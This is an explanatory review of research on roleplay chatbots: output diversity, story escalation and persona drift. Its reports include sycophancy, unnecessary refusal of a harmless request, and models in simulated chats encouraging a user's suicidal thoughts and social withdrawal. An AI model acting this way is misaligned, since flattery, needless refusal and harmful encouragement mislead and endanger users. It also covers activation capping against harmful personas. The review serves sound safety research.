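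The models also played rock paper scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities. The large base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and for Meta's post-trained version the gap was 50 points.

Their poetry contest is closer to roleplay. The large base model and two post-trained versions wrote four-line poems on four everyday topics, and people compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Readers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The contest was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests why training on people's preferences might make writing more predictable.

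Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested a version of this explanation. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to find the answer more helpful if a base model considered it more probable. They call this typicality bias. If α is the strength of the bias and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, then among equally good replies y to a prompt x, training leads to

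π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to a power γ above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If γ were about 1.43, Matthias's chance of proposing would fall from 3.5% to 1.1%, the same drop as lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7.

A user may not be able to undo this by raising the temperature, because the formula applies to whole replies, while temperature acts on one token at a time and makes bad tokens more likely along with unusual ones. The derivation also assumes that training reaches its mathematical optimum. Typicality bias is a plausible cause of narrow output, but we can't tell from the rating data alone how much of the narrowing it explains.

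### How alike are the replies?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, used 100 open-ended queries based on what people had typed to a chatbot. It sampled 50 replies to each query from every model, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, and measured how similar the replies were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of query and model. Replies from different models were also similar to each other, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

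The models do repeat themselves, but a similarity score of 0.8 doesn't on its own show that two replies say the same thing. Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the reanalysis of min-p, worked with another group on *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which found that two replies to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, format and tone. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests.

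Nobody in this dispute has a good set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. The models usually wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time, but people have also used that metaphor since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up on them because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

In their own count of the metaphors, 80.5% of 750 replies from fifteen recent Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models used the river. The other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, along with 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven replies. Much of this variety came from replies that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 replies that committed to one metaphor, as a character's reply normally has to commit to one action, 85.1% used the river.

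### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues recommend verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several replies at once, each with an estimated probability, and then drawing from the list. In poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. A user can also ask only for replies with a stated probability below, say, 10%. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method produced speakers who more often resisted or changed their minds, which could also improve roleplay characters.

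Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list rather than from the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity (2026)* compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached a coverage score of 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model scored 92.4% and 89.3%. These tests involved listing answers, which is not the same as writing fiction.

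Rewording the request can also make replies more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told their models to be a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety in the replies rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Their instruction resembles a short character description, so roleplay models may vary more than the results from plain questions in *Artificial Hivemind* suggest, although much of the extra variety could still be in the wording.

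*Intent Factored Generation* separates ideas from wording. The model first writes a few keywords or a summary at a high temperature, then writes the reply based on that at a lower one. A service could use this to vary what Matthias does while keeping his sentences coherent.

### Repetitive in style, surprising in plot

Roleplay users can reasonably complain both that a model always writes the same way and that they never know what it will do next, because habits of style show up in nearly every message while a single word can change the plot. Suppose that two versions of a reply describe the same candlelit room and the same weary sigh, but Matthias unlocks the door in one and locks it in the other. A similarity score would probably rate them as almost identical, even though they take the story in different directions. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries more alike in wording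 and meaning but no less likely to contradict each other. This is consistent with the example but only suggestive, because summaries have no plot.

Small chances also add up over a story. If a model takes the most predictable turn 90% of the time, the chance of it doing so twenty times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Most stories of that length will contain at least one less predictable turn, even though almost every message seems predictable. The model then continues in its usual style, so the user may see familiar details, such as a character's sigh, in an unfamiliar situation.

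### What repeated runs would measure

Running the same prompt many times can separate chance from other causes. A researcher would keep the model, settings, system prompt, character description and history the same, generate the next reply several hundred times, and count how many replies contain the unwanted content. *SimpleStrat*, another method for varying output, starts from a small test of this kind, in which a model asked to play rock paper scissors answered "rock" in 99 of 100 runs. A single run could not have shown how likely that answer was.

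Suppose a researcher runs each of 100 scenes many times and finds that 10% of the replies are violent. Perhaps every scene turns violent in about a tenth of its runs. Which users get a violent reply is then a matter of chance, and a lower temperature or a stricter cut-off might prevent many of those replies. Or perhaps ten scenes turn violent every time and the other ninety never do. The cause then lies in those ten scenes and how the model learned to respond to them, and changing the temperature would do little. A log with one reply per message isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the 17,305 exchanges recorded in Australia can't be used to work out how much of the violence was due to chance.

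The number of runs matters because the most alarming replies may be rare. A reply with a 3.5% probability has a 17% chance of not appearing in fifty runs. A researcher needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply with a 1% probability at least once.

None of these studies of diversity ran such a test on a companion app, so nobody knows how much of the unwanted content there is due to chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain content that keeps coming back, because post-trained models tend to repeat a few replies when the prompt stays the same. *PRISM (2026)* still describes this as a problem in October 2026. If Matthias proposes in almost every regeneration, the cause is more likely to be his description, the conversation so far or the model's training than chance.

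## Why does a story grow more extreme as the user steers it?

Matthias may raise his voice in one reply by chance. The service then sends his outburst back to the model with the rest of the history, and a calm answer becomes a slightly odd continuation of an angry scene. If the woman writes that her character flinches, the next reply has to fit both an angry innkeeper and a frightened guest. Because each reply becomes part of the input to the next, a small shift in tone makes a further shift in the same direction more likely.

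The model's imitation of the text so far can calm a story as well as escalate it. If a quarrel happens to cool, the calmer text makes peace more likely. Imitation mostly holds a scene at the intensity it has reached, so if stories tend to grow more extreme, something else must push them that way. Three other causes can do this: storytelling conventions that call for higher stakes, the model's tendency to agree with the user, and the user's habit of keeping the versions they like best.

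### How strongly earlier turns bind later ones

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how well a model's behaviour in one turn predicts its behaviour in the next. They asked three open-weight models sequences of related questions and checked each answer for a refusal, a factual error or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). For each behaviour, they added the probability that it recurs after a turn that had it to the probability that it stays absent after a turn that didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference.

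The average sum was 1.31, and refusals were the most persistent. On one set of risky requests, the models refused about 90% of the time if they had refused on the previous turn, but only 33% of the time if they hadn't. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most probable token. The previous turn had a larger effect than turns two or three back.

Some of this persistence may come from the order of the questions. The researchers put similar questions next to each other, and two similar requests may both deserve a refusal. When they shuffled the questions, the effect largely disappeared. They conclude that history matters mainly when a conversation stays on topic, but shuffling would have the same result if similar questions simply got similar answers. In a stricter test on one model, they compared its answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour.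 The sums from that test lie between 1.03 and 1.20, so the previous turn still mattered, but by much less than the headline figure suggests.

An experimenter can also change the history directly. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models answered as the controller, with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the history. With simple instructions, the results were indistinguishable on the main measure. With overloaded instructions, the models' own replies led them into errors within ten turns. In one example, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, which it produced correctly once the correct replies were restored. An AI Dungeon player who edits a bad entry makes the same kind of change, and on this evidence the edit might help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the instructions.

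Replacing the history with a summary can also help. In the reasoning tasks of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models that started at around 0.6 accuracy fell to roughly 0.1 after the twentieth turn. Two of the models scored 0.55 and 0.59 higher on average when they worked from a verified summary of the current state. A summary might not calm a story in the same way, because an accurate one would still include any violence in the scene.

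### Early guesses that later replies build on

The woman who compliments Matthias's coat hasn't said whether she wants a comedy, a romance or a quiet chat. The model has to continue anyway, and if it writes a romance, that romance becomes part of the text.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied how models perform when a user reveals a request bit by bit. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into small pieces, and a simulated user gave the model at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

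The models' best results fell only a little, but the gap between their best and worst results on the same task widened much more. The paper calls this gap unreliability. The models often filled in missing details too early, attempted a full answer, and then relied on that attempt even after new information contradicted it. Results dropped even in two-turn conversations.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but attribute the drop instead to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it. They report that a method aimed at this gap recovers much of the lost performance. Either explanation could apply to Matthias. However, a coding task has a correct answer that the user already knows, while a player often works out what they want as the story goes along. Both papers support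 the idea that early guesses stick, but neither tested fiction or showed that the guesses tend towards sex or violence.

### Stories in which something has to happen

Readers expect a story to have some conflict or surprise, and a model that follows this convention may add a secret, a threat or a stranger at the door. It may do so, for example, after two characters have spent forty messages discussing the weather in a tavern. A user who wanted an uneventful evening would see this as escalation.

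Designers can also write this convention into the software. The storytelling system in *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) counts exchanges, each consisting of one user message and one response. After five exchanges, its prompt encourages sharper developments. From the eighth to the thirteenth, it requires a concrete change (a new location, a revelation or an escalation), and from the fourteenth it steers the story towards an ending. The system also forces a change of scene if the user makes the same choice more than once within the last eight messages.

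This research system shows that a story can become more intense on a schedule, whatever the player does. A new location also satisfies its rule, so a designer can keep a plot moving without making it more violent. This is one system, and it doesn't show that commercial services use such rules or that models follow similar ones without being told.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy can make a story more intense in small steps. If the woman writes that the tax collector deserves a beating, a sycophantic model might have Matthias, the innkeeper, agree and reach for a stick. Her next message then starts from a more violent scene. Such agreement can be an error in a factual conversation, but it is often appropriate in a story because people who improvise together usually accept what their partner adds. This makes sycophancy harder to identify in roleplay.

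*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for mutual reinforcement in ordinary chats between people and AI assistants. Participants from 52 countries talked to four models about their values, controversial subjects, their wellbeing or anything they liked. An automatic grader scored every turn for sycophancy and relationship-seeking (attempts to build a personal bond). The researchers then tested whether one side's score predicted the other side's next score, controlling for the other side's previous score. This analysis covered 505 people in conversations with at least three user turns.

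| Behaviour | User's effect on the model | Model's effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.139 | 0.074 |

All four effects were small but positive and statistically significant, so each side's behaviour predicted more of the same from the other. Multiplying the two numbers in a row shows that, for either behaviour, a push from the user would return to them at about 1% of its original size. This leaves out how each side's own habits carry over from turn to turn, but these results don't show a conversation running out of control. The chats were short and involved no roleplay. The user and the model may also both have been responding to the subject, which would produce a similar pattern without either influencing the other.

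The pattern is stronger in the chat logs of people who came to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Where the model was known, most messages were to or from OpenAI's GPT-4o. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. The paper also calls this figure an odds ratio, and if it is one, the probability rose by less. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest.

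These 19 people reported psychological harm from chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the result can't be generalised to ordinary users. The result is also a correlation. A user is most likely to declare love when the conversation is already romantic, and the chatbot's reply depends on both the earlier conversation and the declaration.

Theory offers some support for the idea that sycophancy helps cause the escalation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who updates their beliefs while talking to a chatbot. The risk of a catastrophic spiral rises with the chatbot's sycophancy, and warning the user about it probably doesn't remove the risk entirely. The model may not apply to roleplay, though, because it concerns beliefs, and a player can send Matthias to war without believing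 anything false.

### Keeping the strongest version

A user can also make a story more extreme by choosing among replies. The following toy model, which doesn't use data from any app, illustrates how.

Suppose that a number measures how intense a scene is. Each new reply starts from the intensity of the last one and adds a random change, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The model is equally likely to make the scene milder or more intense. The user generates several versions of each reply and always keeps the most intense. With three versions, the expected rise per turn is the average of the largest of three random draws from a normal distribution:

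E[max(ε₁, ε₂, ε₃)] = 3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

| Versions per turn | Expected rise per turn | Expected rise over ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |

A user who always keeps the most intense of three versions raises the scene's intensity by 8.5 standard deviations over ten turns. The model has no bias toward intensity, so the whole rise comes from the user's choices. Always keeping the mildest version would lower the intensity by the same amount.

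A story can grow more intense even if the user isn't seeking intensity. If they keep the version they find most interesting, and interest has a correlation of only 0.3 with intensity, the expected rise in intensity is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25 per turn and 2.5 over ten turns. The user might honestly say that the story became more extreme without any encouragement.

When a user keeps the most intense of three replies each time, the story grows steadily more extreme only because the next reply starts from the one the user kept. If each reply started from the same fixed level, this selection would still make every reply 0.85 higher than average, but the tenth would be no more intense than the first.

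Even without selection, the intensity of individual stories varies randomly. After ten turns it has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so roughly one story in six becomes more intense by at least that much, and as many become milder by the same margin. Users probably complain mostly about the stories that become more intense, which could make chance look like a general tendency to escalate.

The toy model leaves out several things that would slow the rise. A real model may drift back towards its default manner. If each reply kept only 80% of the previous intensity, the expected level would stop rising at about 4.2. Post-trained models often produce near-identical versions of a reply, which gives the user less to choose from. Filters can cap the intensity, and users get tired of intense scenes. The toy model also leaves out what the user writes, which could push the story either way. It assumes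 that intensity varies neatly along a scale, and nobody has such a scale for real scenes.

People often revise their stories. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) collected 275,635 story prompts from people who had free access to ChatGPT in return for publishing their chats. They linked similar prompts into 24,291 "edit trees", which show how users returned to an earlier version and changed it. About 40% of the edits concerned the plot. Half the trees had no more than three prompts, but the largest had 1,811. Roleplay was much less common than prose, but some of the longest trees were roleplay.

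In 94.2% of cases, the closest earlier version of a prompt was in a different chat. Users mostly revised a story by starting a new chat, where the old replies were normally no longer part of the input. Selection can therefore continue from one chat to the next through the user's own text.

Among trees with at least five prompts, those with explicit prompts (sexual, fetish or body-humour content) were 1.78 times as large as other trees by the same users. Among trees without refusals, they were still 1.54 times as large, so repeated attempts after a refusal don't fully explain the difference. Explicit prompts appeared in 42% of trees with five to nine prompts and 76% of those with fifty or more. Escalation could explain this increase, but so could the fact that a larger tree has more chances to contain at least one explicit prompt. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report whether prompts became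 more explicit from one edit to the next, so the data shows that users do a lot of selecting but not whether they favour more explicit content.

### What happens when models talk to each other

Connecting two models is one way to see what the loop does without a human user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, adjusted for the topic, and compared where the conversations ended.

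Copies of the same model tended to end their debates in a broad region specific to that model, which Ko and Geiping call attractor-like. Some regions were more distinct than others, with Gemini Flash the furthest from its nearest neighbour and Nemotron the closest, relative to the spread of each model's own final replies. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three different random seeds, which change the sampled words, the conversations ended in comparable places. Neutral discussions without assigned sides also ended in different regions for different models.

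When two different models talked to each other, they influenced each other unequally. Their movement was scored on a scale from 0, where a model finishes where it would have with its own copy, to 1, where it finishes where its partner would have. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Across 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were on average only 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to its own copy, and one pair moved slightly apart.

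These feedback loops led to predictable end states, but not usually to extreme opinions. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level of support for the topic without becoming steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

The best-known exception involves conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, with no user to steer them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that these conversations repeatedly reached what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. Ko and Geiping report that this happened in more than 90% of the conversations, which moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very little vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, but the cause remains poorly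 understood.

When a person talks to a character, they replace one of the two models, so these results apply directly to only half of the conversation. The model still responds to a history full of its own text, and some models may yield to a user more easily than others, as they did to a partner model. But people get bored, change the subject and remember why they started the conversation. The comparison is probably closest when the user contributes little, as when an AI Dungeon player keeps submitting empty turns. The model then continues mostly from its own writing, though it still has no partner model to agree with it.

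### Does the user start it?

Users have reported characters who proposed after one compliment or turned sexual without encouragement, so a story can escalate without deliberate steering. The user's words may still have had some effect, since even a compliment is a small cue, but these reports cast doubt on the idea that users generally get what they ask for.

The character's creator may have supplied the cue for a story to grow more extreme. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* describes a character set-up that establishes only the characters' sexuality and that the user is their roommate. The opening then invites the user to respond to those two facts, so even a polite reply takes up a subject the creator chose. The researchers didn't label the set-up as intimate, but thought it strongly suggested intimacy.

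Many tests can show how a model handles pressure but not who started an escalation, because the researchers decided in advance that the simulated user would escalate. In *CoMPASS* (2026), which measures whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, the simulated user must keep pressing after the chatbot objects, and by default continues to the last turn. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) also scripted a gradual pace, because simulated users given only a personality in its pilot studies often became hostile immediately or stayed emotionally flat.

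Simulated users may also affect the model differently from real ones. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, the user's effect on the model reversed. More sycophancy from the simulated user predicted slightly less from the model in the next turn, and the same was true of relationship-seeking. A simulation could therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs with real users. This simulation was fairly simple, though, and a better one might behave more like the participants.

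The direct test would hold a roleplay scene constant and change only the user's messages. A limited search found no 2026 experiment that does this. The nearest is *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), in which users of eight model configurations either become steadily more abusive over five turns or stay frustrated without insulting the assistant. It covers ordinary tasks such as coding and planning, and the second group is not a causal control, according to the paper, because it is smaller and its wording differs in several ways. To test Matthias, a researcher could add a compliment, a remark about the weather or a request for the bill to the same calm history, and generate several hundred replies to each. Repeating this with a heated history would show how much his next outburst depends on what the woman has just typed and how much on what he has already said.

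## How long do system prompts and character descriptions keep hold?

Matthias is bad-tempered because his description says so. Before the woman's first message, the description may make up much of the model's input. But by the hundredth message it is a few lines above a long conversation, and his behaviour may depend more on the conversation.

### What the model receives at each turn

Stored facts about the user or the story often come between the character description and the conversation in the model's input. Creators can also add example dialogue, a few invented exchanges in the character's voice. Matthias's creator might write one in which a guest asks for soup and he tells her it's finished. This gives the model a sample of his manner to imitate, which the word "gruff" does not.

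Some programs let the user or creator write a short note that the software inserts near the end of the input on every turn. For example, a note that a character named Matthias distrusts strangers stays close to the newest message, however long the conversation becomes.

Suppose the context window holds 8,000 tokens. If the fixed parts take 2,000 and the software reserves 500 for the reply, 5,500 remain for the conversation, or about 55 messages of 100 tokens each. If the software then drops the oldest messages to make room, the description stays but the scene in which Matthias learned the woman's name is lost. If it replaces those messages with a summary, her name may survive, but the way he spoke to her probably won't. The software may also drop the example dialogue, which leaves the recent conversation as the only sample of his manner, a problem if his manner has already changed.

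A character may forget events because the context window is full. But his personality can change while his description is still in the input, even in conversations too short to fill the window, so a full window can't explain that change.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, introduced a way to measure this change. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100, which covered characters, languages, answer formats and facts to remember. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the test question, written in English, was what the model would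 do as a tourist in London, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

In 200 conversations between two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other's, which it could only infer from the other's messages. A gruff innkeeper might similarly pick up a cheerful guest's manner. The model still drifted when its partner had no special instructions, so imitation of the partner's prompt doesn't explain all of the drift.

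Eight rounds is a short conversation on a companion app. But the test used early models, and it can't fully separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of talking to another model.

### How much attention the prompt receives

To generate a token, a language model of this kind combines information from all the tokens before it. Each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the system prompt has s tokens and α(t, i) is the weight on token i at step t, its share of the attention is

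π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, s)

If a head spread its attention evenly, this share would be s/t. A 200-token prompt would receive 20% of the attention when the input was 1,000 tokens long and 2.5% when it was 8,000. Over the course of a 300-token reply to the 1,000-token input, the share would fall from 20% to about 15%.

Li and colleagues observed a different pattern in 12 conversations with a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model generated a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Input length therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the other speaker's messages seem to matter more than the model's own.

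The researchers offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model. Text that the language model generates from a prompt stays within a narrow region of its internal representations, while a user's words can widen that region. If this is right, fifty turns of AI Dungeon without player input should weaken the player's instructions less than fifty turns of lively conversation. The researchers did not test this prediction, and the pattern they published comes from only one of the language model's roughly 1,000 attention heads.

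They also acknowledge that they had shown only a correlation between drift and falling attention. A change of subject, for example, could cause both. They therefore increased the attention directly with a method called split-softmax, which replaces the share π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.8, a share of 2.5% becomes about 5.2%. The larger model then followed its prompt more closely, but strong settings lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, especially in later rounds, but used more of the context window.

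Increasing a model's attention to its prompt makes it follow the prompt better. This doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift, because more attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

### Characters that fade into the assistant

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of two models influencing each other by using fixed lists of questions. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In one version, the models answered interview questions about the character's life and opinions. In the other, they answered ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut off each conversation at ten points and gave the model the same tests at each point.

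The characters gradually lost their knowledge, style and consistency in both versions, especially with the ordinary requests. In personality tests, they became less like the fictional character and more like the same model with no character assigned. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model with a character from the model without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models also drifted, but less. No conversation used more than about three quarters of the model's context window, so the character's description stayed in context throughout.

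The characters also complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without a character at first, but their refusal rate later rose towards that of the models without one. In one example, Lestat initially answered a question about hurting someone but refused it after 102 rounds.

Some of the new refusals were mistakes. The character Mary Sibley, a scheming witch, was at first willing to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television show, but later refused the same harmless request. Such unnecessary refusals increased only in the interview version. Someone using a companion app would probably feel that an assistant had replaced the character in the middle of a scene.

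The refusal results are more reliable than the fidelity scores. A language model judged both, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its ratings. The two agreed on 98% of the refusals. They gave the same fidelity score only 64% of the time, though 94% of their fidelity scores were within one point of each other.

### Why other characters escalate

Luz de Araujo and colleagues put the same fixed questions to every character, and the next question usually changed the subject. No user responded to Lestat's flirting or kept the most dramatic of three replies. The conversations therefore had little chance to develop the feedback between user and model that can make a scene more extreme. This may explain why the results differ from those for companion characters that encouraged simulated users in crisis, and from stories that become steadily more violent.

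A character probably fades into the default assistant most often when the user asks for practical help or keeps changing the subject. Escalation is more likely when every message continues the same scene, because the recent text supports that scene even if the original description has lost influence. The slower loss of character in the interviews is consistent with this, but none of these studies compared a practical conversation with an escalating story using the same character.

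A character can also drift from its description without becoming more like an assistant. If Matthias stops being gruff and becomes passionate, he has lost his persona and the scene has escalated. The refusal tests might not detect this, because they consist of separate requests and don't measure how intense a romance or quarrel has become. A character could become better at refusing dangerous instructions while becoming more possessive.

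### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of persona drift in the activations of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Activations are the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token as it processes text. The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers.

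For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from answers in which the model had actually taken on the role, according to another language model. They also averaged the activations from answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

v = average for the default assistant − average for the roles

A reply's position along this axis shows how closely its activations resemble those of the default assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while ghost and bard are near the other. The researchers found a similar direction when they looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, without using the assistant's answers. This makes it less likely that the axis is just a product of how they defined it.

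They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Another model played the user, and the tested models had no assigned character. In coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved much further away. Lestat moved in the opposite direction, starting as a character and becoming more like an assistant.

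The messages that moved models away from the assistant included emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Users of companion apps might well send any of these. Requests for checklists, edits and practical explanations kept the models near the assistant end.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user writes next.

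In one case study, researchers told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information. Several ordinary how-to questions moved it back towards the assistant end, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the runs, although it had complied with earlier harmful requests. Requests for recipes and travel plans may have affected Lestat in the same way. Asking Matthias about the inn may keep him in character better than asking him for help with a spreadsheet.

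Across the roles, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52). The kind of character also matters, because the demon gave harmful replies more often than the angel even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

### Limiting how far the model can move

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to stop models from moving too far along the axis. They call it activation capping, although it works here as a minimum. If h is the model's activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

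h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If the minimum is 4 and the position is 1, the formula moves the activation 3 units towards the assistant. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. The researchers applied this to every token at several layers of Qwen and Llama.

With the best settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to requests that assigned them a harmful persona. They did no worse overall on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But these requests had worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three original models, so a 60% reduction would still leave many harmful replies. The researchers also chose the best settings by comparing many on these tests, so the result may look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

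In simulated conversations with distressed users, Qwen presented itself as one user's only companion and supported their withdrawal from other people. Llama did not treat another user's situation as an emergency and encouraged their suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the users' messages with the limit in place, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama acknowledged the suicidal user's distress.

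None of the four ability tests measured roleplay. Qwen could still play the broker with the limit in place, but a character such as Matthias might become blander. A companion company would need to test for this before using the method. The experiments also did not include frontier models or real users.

### Reminding the model who it is

Most users can't change a model's activations, but the software can remind the model of its character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder. Four recent models played students with moderate or severe ADHD symptoms who were talking to a friend about school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the character was losing the traits in its description.

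Some reminders repeated the full description, while others were two-sentence instructions for the model to remember its persona. The software inserted them on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting point. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's current and original symptoms and wrote an instruction about what to correct. Each reminder stayed in the input for only one reply.

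| Reminder | Score at first rating | Score at last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

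All the reminders helped, but none stopped the drift. The last column covers only the period after reminders could begin to take effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points in total, about 8 of them before that period. This is why even the condition with an 87% reduction ended almost 8 points below its starting score. Earlier reminders might help, but the study didn't test them.

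Waiting for signs of drift worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule. The full description worked slightly better than the two-sentence reminder in the combined results, but the difference was not significant for moderate or severe symptoms separately.

The specific corrections were clearly the most effective, but the test favoured them. The model that wrote them received scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, so it could target those symptoms directly. Leins and colleagues also didn't test these corrections on a fixed schedule. For Matthias, an equivalent correction would tell the model that he has become too talkative and should distrust the guest's next question. This seems more useful than telling it to remember his persona, but someone would have to decide which traits to measure.

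Some of the measured drift may also come from the conversation itself. A student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, so the judges may see fewer symptoms even if the character hasn't changed. Comparing conversations with and without reminders partly controls for this, because they all had the same general subject.

### Drift that appears early and stays

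Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested a reminder in a very different setting. They studied 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, in which people used AI coding assistants for up to 2,484 turns. At various points, they copied the conversation and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that might say it had no preferences in a fresh chat might choose Python after a long session.

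In tests of 23 models on one session, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with their answers after meaningless filler text of the same length. Length alone therefore can't explain the shift. However, most of the models were continuing a conversation written by a different model, so the result may partly reflect imitation of that model's style.

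The change was usually present at the first measurement and didn't steadily increase. The software shortened the conversation to save space 169 times across the 57 sessions, and on average this barely changed the size of the drift. If roleplay works the same way, summarizing an old scene won't restore Matthias's temper, but coding sessions are weak evidence about roleplay.

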